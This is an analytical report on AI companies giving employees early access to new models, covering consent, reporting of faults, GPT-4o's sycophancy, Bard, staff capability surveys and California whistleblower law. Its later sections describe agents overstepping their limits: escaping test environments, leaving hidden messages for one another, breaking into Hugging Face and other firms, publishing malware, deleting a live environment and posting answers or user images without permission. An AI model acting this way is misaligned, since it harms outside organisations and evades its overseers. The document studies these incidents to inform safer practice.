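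Resnik's *Employees as Research Participants* (2016) opposes blanket bans on employees taking part in research because such bans can harm their welfare and restrict their freedom. Resnik proposes instead that taking part, refusing or withdrawing should have no effect on hiring, promotion, appraisal or other benefits, and that consent forms should state this clearly.

Specialists disagree about whether people who work on a study should be allowed to enroll in it. Owens and colleagues would normally allow it, with safeguards. They had advised RECOVER, a study of long Covid at 198 sites. Many sites had already enrolled their own investigators and staff, while some local ethics committees had forbidden it. Lynch, Lundin and Meagher (2021), in *Ethical Inclusion of Health Care Workers in Covid-19 Research*, would let research staff join their own Covid-19 studies only if taking part might benefit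 them in a way that nothing else could.

The groups may differ partly because they had different risks in mind. RECOVER mainly observed people, whereas health workers were also joining trials of vaccines and preventive drugs. For an AI model with ordinary faults, the more permissive view seems right. For an early version that may do serious damage, Lynch and colleagues' condition is a better guide. A safety researcher who has to run long agent sessions to study them could meet a similar condition, but a receptionist who wants help with the visitor list could not.

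Privacy is a problem even when people are glad to take part. Owens and colleagues describe an investigator who learns about coworkers' medical histories from the study records and worries about finding a diagnosis of depression. They also warn that staff who know how a psychiatric interview works may give the answers their coworkers want. Employees using an AI model face much the same problems if people they know read the records.

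*A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health* describes a trial in which managers send out the invitations but can't see anyone's data or find out who took part. This is a sensible arrangement, and an AI company could use it for surveys about loneliness or reliance on a chatbot. The company couldn't fully apply it when monitoring agents for security, because somebody has to know whose agent is taking credentials. But it could keep those records out of performance reviews.

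### Tesla's dismissal of John Bernal

Employees also have to be able to say what went wrong without fearing for their jobs. John Bernal labelled data for Tesla's Autopilot team and used the unfinished version of Full Self-Driving in his own car. He both praised and criticised it on his YouTube channel, AI Addict. In February 2022 he posted a video of the car turning too sharply in San Jose and hitting a pylon between the road and a bike lane. Tesla fired him six days later, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Fired Worker Who Posted YouTube Video of FSD Accident*.

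Bernal said his manager cited improper use of the software and a conflict of interest over the channel, but refused to put any reason in writing. Tesla also suspended his access to the software, citing his recent driving data. The company did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The timing suggests that the video mattered, but does not prove it. Tesla may have had a legitimate complaint, since the video showed the car running a red light while Bernal was responsible for it.

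Whatever Tesla's real reason for dismissing Bernal, other employees could easily have concluded that it was dangerous to show the software failing. Tesla had given Full Self-Driving first to employees and vocal fans, and asked them to post about it "responsibly and selectively". Four months before the dismissal, the car safety regulator NHTSA had expressed concern about reports that confidentiality agreements discouraged testers from portraying the system negatively. Bernal seems to have accepted the programme's purpose. He told WBUR's *First person behind the wheel of a self driving Tesla* (2022) that the software took a lot of concentration to use properly, which was why Tesla gave it to selected people before the public.

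Google handled its commuting employees better, because those who broke the rules lost the car, not their jobs. An AI company could likewise withdraw a careless user's access to a new agent, and discipline the user only for conduct it had banned in advance. Otherwise, employees will learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes, and therefore about the many model failures that involve a user's mistake.

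### Is it just a work tool?

An AI company could object that this treats an ordinary work tool like an experimental drug. Employers often change their software without asking staff to sign consent forms. Managers are entitled to decide which tools their staff use, and requiring an ethics committee to approve every new version of a model would cause long delays for little benefit.

Pugh and colleagues give this objection some support. They rely on an analysis by Kolstoe and others that distinguishes research from activities such as health surveillance and clinical audit by its purpose, what is done to people and what data are collected. Research usually follows a planned, documented method whose results should apply to a larger population. Pugh and colleagues think there are good reasons not to call something research if other ethical rules cover it adequately, because review is slow and costly.

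By these criteria, most employee use of an AI model is not research. An engineer who uses the model to fix a bug is doing their job, and an automated system that checks the records for misconduct resembles health surveillance. Giving a new agent to half of the teams, chosen at random, would be closer to research, though the company would be studying the agent more than the people. Giving half of the employees, chosen at random, a warmer chatbot and surveying their moods would clearly be research on people.

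The objection is right about much of the paperwork, but a company can still have substantial duties to employees it isn't studying. An employer who installs a new cutting machine doesn't need the operators' permission, but does need to tell them where it can catch their hands. If using a new model is ordinary work, the company has less need to make it voluntary, but warning employees about the risks is just as necessary.

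The objection also assumes that the new tool is about as safe as other office tools, but a company would soon stop using an email program with Mythos Preview's early record.

### Where to draw the line

The severity of the risk should be assessed before consent, because even real consent does not make an unreasonable risk acceptable. Pugh and colleagues judge whether a self-experiment is reasonable by asking how large the known risk is, whether it could be reduced, whether more research could be done first, and whether the likely benefits justify it. Even if every Anthropic employee was eager to use Mythos Preview, the staff phase does not meet this standard, because the company could have reduced the risk by starting with fewer permissions.

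If the risk is reasonable, a company should require employees to use a model only when it is about as safe as the tools they already have. If the model is riskier than that, the company should ask for volunteers and make sure that employees lose nothing important by refusing. If it is studying the employees themselves, it should follow standard practice for research on people, even if no law requires it to. The table applies these rules to four requests.

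| What the company wants from its staff | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Routine work with a new model whose faults resemble the old one's | Explain the faults. It may make use compulsory. |
| Long sessions with an agent that has broad access and little record | Ask for volunteers, beginning with the people who built it, and let everyone else keep the old model. |
| Weeks with a randomly chosen chatbot, with questions about mood and relationships | Have outside researchers run the study with full consent, and keep names from managers. |
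| Exposure to a serious chance of death or lasting injury | Don't ask, even if people would volunteer. |

A model can move from one row to another. An agent that has worked safely for two months may become an ordinary tool, and an update that gives it new permissions may make it experimental again. Somebody has to decide which row applies each time, and it should not be the manager whose deadline depends on the agent.

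The receptionist, the researcher and the contractor may also need different treatment when they use the same model. Asking a researcher with shares and other job offers to volunteer is fairly safe, because that person can refuse. If a contractor refuses, the agency may send somebody else. The company could therefore leave contractors out of the riskiest work, or guarantee their hours in writing whether or not they accept it. Some contractors will want the work, but a company that leaves them out can pay them for other tasks.

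### When staff are harmed

Even careful consent doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. In the United States, workers' compensation generally covers an injured employee's medical costs and part of their lost wages without the employee having to prove that the employer was at fault. In return, the employee usually can't sue the employer over the injury.

Workers' compensation is better suited to physical injuries, such as a crushed hand, than to the harms an AI model is likely to do in an office. It generally doesn't pay for a leaked document, a month of ruined work or a damaged reputation. Many states restrict claims for psychological injury without a physical injury, so an employee who became dependent on a chatbot might get nothing. Independent contractors are normally not covered, although they may be able to sue.

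How the company described the activity may also matter. An injury from using the model is easier to connect to the employment if using it was part of the job. If the company called it a voluntary study or a perk, an insurer has more room to argue that it was not work. Workers' compensation would ordinarily not cover an accident on a private trip, even in a case like that of Hans von Ohain, who had Tesla's software through his employee discount. A company that describes early access as a privilege may therefore leave employees with less protection than if it had ordered them to use the model.

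The company can close these gaps itself by promising in advance to restore lost work, pay for legal help if the model exposes someone's private information, and pay for counselling with a therapist who doesn't report to the employer. Contractors should get the same promises, since the model can harm them just as badly. These promises would cost little if the model is as safe as the company believes.

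Employees also need protection from blame. In the evaluation shutdown, the researcher had given Mythos Preview a reasonable instruction. If the company treats the damage as the researcher's mistake, the next employee in that position will have a good reason not to report it.

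## When staff raise concerns and the company decides

Employees who don't expect blame are more likely to report a fault, but a report protects the public only if the company acts on it. If employees' findings can't change a model or delay its launch, customers get the same model on the same day as they would have if employees hadn't used it first.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite doubts among its own expert testers. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how this happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

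OpenAI reviewed each update in several ways. Offline evaluations scored the model on prepared sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people use and rate them.

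The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on these impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

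The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some users had the update for up to five days. The withdrawal was quick but came too late for anyone who had already acted on bad advice. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so users had little reason to distrust a friendlier ChatGPT.

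The A/B test with users was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

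Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' vibe checks. That seems right, although it is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't reveal how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and if they feel uneasy about all of them, their unease is worthless as a warning.

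Testers' vague unease can be useful evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind. Users like 90% of the good updates and 80% of the faulty ones, since flattery is pleasant. Testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones, independently of what users think. A successful user trial then lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9%. If the testers are also uneasy, the chance rises to 28%, and the company should probably take another week to find out what is bothering them. But people at a launch meeting could easily give more weight to the trial, because it produced a number and the testers couldn't say what was wrong.

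After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. These changes address what went wrong, but outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI has blocked a launch under the new rule. OpenAI was also slow to deal with emotional reliance, a closely related problem. Its researchers were already studying it in April, six months before the company added tests for it to the standard set.

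### Google's Bard

Google asked staff to test Bard, its chatbot competitor to ChatGPT, shortly before introducing it in March 2023. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, a republished Bloomberg report, quotes one employee who called Bard "a pathological liar" and another who found it "cringe-worthy". Others described dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. In February, one employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal group and asked colleagues not to launch it. About 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed.

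Google launched its chatbot despite reported objections from employees. PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* repeats Bloomberg's claim that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation by her team just before the launch. Google had reportedly declared a competitive "code red" over ChatGPT.

All of this comes from Bloomberg, which relied on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. People who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than their colleagues. Others at Google thought the safety checks worked and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots. PC Gamer and the other outlets that repeated the story add little independent evidence. SiliconANGLE (2023) points out that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot stated falsehoods just as confidently, so Google may have reasoned that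 Bard would add little to a risk the public already faced.

Google's staff did what internal testers are supposed to do. They found a serious fault, described it plainly and told thousands of colleagues. Google went ahead anyway, and OpenAI also went ahead after its testers gave a vague warning. Better reporting therefore won't protect the public unless someone who can delay a launch is willing to do so.

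Companies do sometimes hold a model back because of what they find internally. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, but it had evidence that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and a working attack is much harder to overrule than a tester's impression.

### Why staff may not report what they see

Employees may also keep their doubts to themselves. Most people who join an AI company are excited about its work, and excitement affects what they notice. In the first weeks of internal use, some of Anthropic's staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic mainly checked positive claims,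 so it is less clear whether staff also misjudged the model's failures.

Company shares and launch deadlines also discourage reporting. An employee whose savings depend on a successful launch may honestly conclude that a fault can wait for the next version, and reporting it in the final week makes trouble for every colleague working on the release.

Employees may also fear breaking a confidentiality agreement or angering their employer. In June 2024, several former OpenAI employees signed an open letter alleging that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Other employees will have heard these allegations, and someone unsure what an agreement forbids may prefer not to put a worry in writing, even internally.

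The most common reason is probably that people work around faults. One Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors in one session, and still found mistakes after twice asking the model to check its facts. Anthropic knows about this session because it appeared among internal reports of problems. Other employees presumably correct such errors and move on, which leaves a sound tutorial but no record of how much checking it needed. Hans von Ohain did something similar when he kept pulling his Tesla back onto the road and treated the swerving as normal.

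Under-reporting makes common faults look rare. Suppose 40 employees encounter the same fault and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The company has an 87% chance of receiving at least one report, so it will probably learn that the fault exists. But it should expect only two reports, and if it has 3,000 employees, it may conclude that hardly anyone is affected. If employees assume that a colleague has already reported the fault, and the chance falls to 1% each, the company has only a 33% chance of receiving any report. Automated log monitoring helps because it doesn't depend on employees' willingness to report faults, but it can't record their sense that something is wrong.

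### Staff as judges of what a model can do

Companies also ask their staff how capable a new model is, and the answers can affect which precautions the companies take. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic used to rule out that a model had reached this threshold by testing it on automated research tasks. Mythos Preview did so well on these tasks that Anthropic could no longer use the results to rule this out, and had to rely more on people's judgement.

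Of the 18 employees Anthropic surveyed, one thought the model could already do an entry-level researcher's job, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to soon. Respondents said it was worse than a junior colleague at managing vague week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. Anthropic considered the results consistent with a model below the threshold. It also argued that a fourfold gain in staff productivity would less than double the pace of progress, because research needs computing power as well as people. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Anthropic was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

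Eighteen people are too few to measure staff opinion well. Five of 18 is 28%, but even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 53%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, five of 16 respondents had at first given a similar answer. The share hardly changed even though Mythos Preview was far more capable. The samples are too small to show whether opinion had stayed the same.

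METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes other problems with how Anthropic handled the earlier survey. Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, then reported that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five had never said that the model didn't meet it, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But if a company questions only the people who gave worrying answers, the result can only become more reassuring.

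The lowest estimate employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. Employees also read in the survey that it was a main input to the decision on the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people and letting them give any percentage.

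With Mythos Preview, Anthropic avoided the one-sided follow-up by not questioning anyone further. It suspected that the numbers would fall, and it could have tested this by talking to all 18 employees. Some of the 13 who had given less worrying answers might have changed to more worrying ones.

Employees' interests could bias such a survey either way. A researcher who is proud of the model and owns shares in the company may overrate it. Others may underrate it, because a model that crosses the threshold brings extra precautions and perhaps delays, and because few people like to say that software could do their job. The majority could also be wrong, since the one employee who said yes may have used the model for the work it does best.

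METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating research. While only its staff have the model, a company has no record of public use to check their opinions against, so those opinions carry the most weight at that stage.

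### Whistleblower protection in California

An employee whose company ignores a warning can take it to the authorities, and California protects some employees who do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of very large models from punishing or contractually silencing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk or breach exists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

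Developers with revenues above $500 million must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. A concern can reach the board without the approval of a manager whose deadline it threatens. But a model could launch and cause harm between quarterly reports, and these provisions don't require the board to delay a launch.

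The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the law fits with California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. The table applies both laws to several concerns.

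| Concern | Who has protection when reporting it |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic risk, with no breach of the law | Covered employees |
| A materially false company statement about catastrophic risk | Any employee |
| A chatbot that flatters people in distress | Probably nobody, unless it breaks another law |
| Any of these, noticed by a contractor | Probably nobody |

SB 53 would therefore not have covered the doubts about GPT-4o and Bard. A sycophantic chatbot could harm many people, but the harm would occur in separate conversations and not in one of the ways the law lists.

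Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI, this could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. An engineer who sees an agent take credentials during ordinary work can't be sure of being covered. Contractors often do red-teaming and safety evaluations, but legislators removed their protection from the bill to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large AI company, although an employee can also sue for damages.

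### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the letter to OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

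*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the open letter's first-day list of signatories, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Staff who hadn't signed may have disagreed with the letter or may not have seen it yet.

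On the first day, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed the letter anonymously, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Some of them may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. But if so many people prefer not to put their names to a mild request that their employers support, employees are probably even less willing to object openly to a launch planned for next month.

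The letter's wording had to be general to attract so many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that it played down the danger, while thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. A letter like this can show a government that concern is widespread, but it doesn't help an executive identify what is wrong with a particular model.

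It does give one reason why companies override their staff. Each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and experts told Nolan that a company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws accepted much of this argument in a letter urging the companies to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). Competition is a serious obstacle to halting the training of more powerful models for months, but it is a poor excuse for launching the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have kept the existing version for another week while it asked its testers what felt wrong.

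## Harm to people outside the company

Delaying a launch protects outsiders only from harms that depend on public access to the model. While only employees can use a model, it may still have internet access, and employees may use it to maintain services that millions of customers rely on. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies and evaluators relied too heavily on testing before public release. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or agents may do things nobody intended. Testing before release is better suited to products such as toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them. Mistakes in employees' ordinary work with AI can also interrupt a service or expose customers' data.

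METR mostly described what might happen. By the autumn of 2026, agents being tested had broken into several outside organisations, and mistakes in everyday work had affected services and data at two large technology companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

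In the test, each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But the agents found flaws in an internal service they all used, left messages there for one another, and got onto the internet through it. Then they looked for the answers on other companies' computers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
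|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on the shared service. |
| Late May | An agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the service, and OpenAI's security team opened an incident. OpenAI later rebuilt the service and resumed testing. |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. |
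| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the public before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. A company can switch off an internal model quickly, but only if it knows there is a problem. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs six weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

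The agents obtained some private data and gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services. The break-in didn't improve their test scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it. A few agents refused to take part. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

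### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

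In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers use to install packages. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used that company's credentials. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

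Anthropic found these incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Victims can't be relied on to report the damage, so the company whose model causes it has to look for it.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence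 was unambiguous.

In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, security experts blame the people who set up the tests, and one calls the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and not an "autonomous rebellion". They're right that a properly sealed environment would have stopped Anthropic's models. But companies will keep making configuration mistakes, so it also matters what a model does when its environment isn't sealed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often.

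### How far the break-ins apply to staff use

All these break-ins happened during security evaluations, not while employees were using the models for everyday work. The models had been told to attack something, they lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, and some of OpenAI's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI was monitoring most of its employees' coding agents at the time, but not these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

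The break-ins show that a model can harm outsiders even when no outsider has access to it, but they are not evidence that an engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug is likely to cause a break-in. They also complicate the obvious way to make staff use safer, which is to test the model for longer first, because testing a capable agent can itself do damage. Similarly, when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own security testing, the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

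One cause of the Hugging Face break-in, very hard or impossible tasks, also exists in ordinary work. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Employees also sometimes give an agent an impossible task by accident, as happened with Mythos Preview, though few will let it keep trying for as long as OpenAI's test did.

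Limiting a model to staff reduces the occasions for harm, but the risk may fall by less than use does. The imaginary staff of 3,000 used earlier have 300,000 exposures a week, while the public has 1.2 billion, or 4,000 times as many. But OpenAI found that its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If employees used a version without these protections, and the same ratio applied, their 300,000 exposures would carry as much risk as 30 million public ones. The public would then cause about 40 times as many break-ins as the staff, rather than 4,000 times as many. The ratio comes from an extreme test and may be much smaller in ordinary work, but it's a reason not to assume that a lightly protected model is safe just because few people use it.

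The companies are still finding out how common such behaviour is. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining incidents in which models bypassed guardrails or escaped test environments, or tried to. Some of these incidents occurred in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Agents have clearly left their test environments more than once. Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, which may turn out to be true of its severity.

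### Outages and exposed data

Everyday internal use has produced smaller harms, and the companies involved dispute how much AI was to blame. In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to a cost-tracking tool. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

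Amazon replied that an employee's error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", was the cause, not AI. It said the brief interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", had occurred after engineers let an agent work without intervening. Amazon says the claim about a second AWS outage is entirely false.

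The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon says. But most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to fix a fault in it, and broad permissions are more dangerous when given to an agent that doesn't hesitate. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which is sensible under either explanation.

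An agent can also cause harm without touching a live system, by giving bad advice to someone who can. In March 2026, Amazon explained several outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's account of the only outage that involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon says its systems then let the engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

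ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a similar incident at Meta. An engineer asked colleagues a technical question on an internal forum. One of them had an AI agent analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When an employee acted on it, a large amount of data became visible to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the data included users' information, and that Meta said none of it had left the company.

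Blocking the agent's access to the internet or the data would not have prevented the exposure at Meta, because the employee already had the necessary permissions and supplied them. Companies therefore need to check risky changes whether a person or an agent proposed them.

These incidents were minor compared with the break-ins, and Amazon and Meta have both had outages and data problems that didn't involve AI. The staff weren't trying a new frontier model before the public, but the incidents are useful because they came from ordinary work. Nobody can calculate a rate from them, since the public heard about each one through the press and companies rarely announce a small outage that an agent caused.

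### Theft and misuse by insiders

A model is worth stealing as soon as a company has trained it. METR points out that the risk of theft remains even if the company stops using the model, because a thief needs only the weights. A staff phase can add to this risk by giving more people and agents access to systems near the model.

Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 suggests that companies may start a staff phase before their security is ready. In early April, about six weeks after employees got Mythos Preview, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic says the model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and employees' use of agents had outgrown older access controls. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts that could reach model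 weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had finished by early summer. Anthropic deserves credit for interrupting other work to do this, and it doesn't report that anyone stole the model. But it would have been better to do more of the work before February, when employees got the model.

Insiders can harm outsiders without stealing anything, for example by using a model to attack a rival or a government. METR worries that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that testing it only after staff have begun using it does nothing to prevent this. METR bases this concern on reasoning and gives no actual cases. Logs and access controls should deter most employees, but they are less useful against the executives who decide what the company logs and who reads the logs.

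### Bystanders have not consented

Even employees who freely agree to use a risky agent can't consent for people outside the company. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious software had not agreed to be part of Anthropic's tests.

Some bystanders have agreed to let a company use their data, but not in the way its agents used it. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports 53 cases in which agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had most of the images removed. All of the images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. At most, these users had permitted OpenAI to train on the images, and they had surely not permitted anyone to post them online.

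A company can't ask everyone on the internet for permission, and consent isn't the only possible justification for exposing people to a risk. Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens don't ask everyone in their city for permission. METR's comparison of AI companies with these researchers is helpful because society requires the researchers to take strong security measures long before they have a product. The public also knows that such laboratories exist. METR argues that a company that develops a model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent.

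Companies have sometimes kept quiet even after an incident. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and the company said nothing about it for weeks, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question and reported it in research publications (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It admitted that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents. By late September it had notified dozens of outside parties.

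People need to know within days that an agent has been in their systems, so that they can change their passwords and check what is missing. A research paper is therefore a poor way to tell them. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. That was reasonably quick, although the earliest break-in had happened about three months earlier.

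### Keeping a model inside for good

Companies normally release a new model to outsiders after a period of staff-only use, but some employees now wonder whether they should. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Proposals include keeping future frontier models internal permanently and ceasing to train new ones. The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees hold each view.

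Keeping a model inside the company would certainly prevent some harm. Fraudsters couldn't use it, rivals couldn't copy it by collecting its answers, and isolated teenagers couldn't come to depend on it. The public might still get some of the benefits, because the company could sell products and research that the model had helped to make. Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that found it, but it's harder for them to check a business plan or a medical recommendation.

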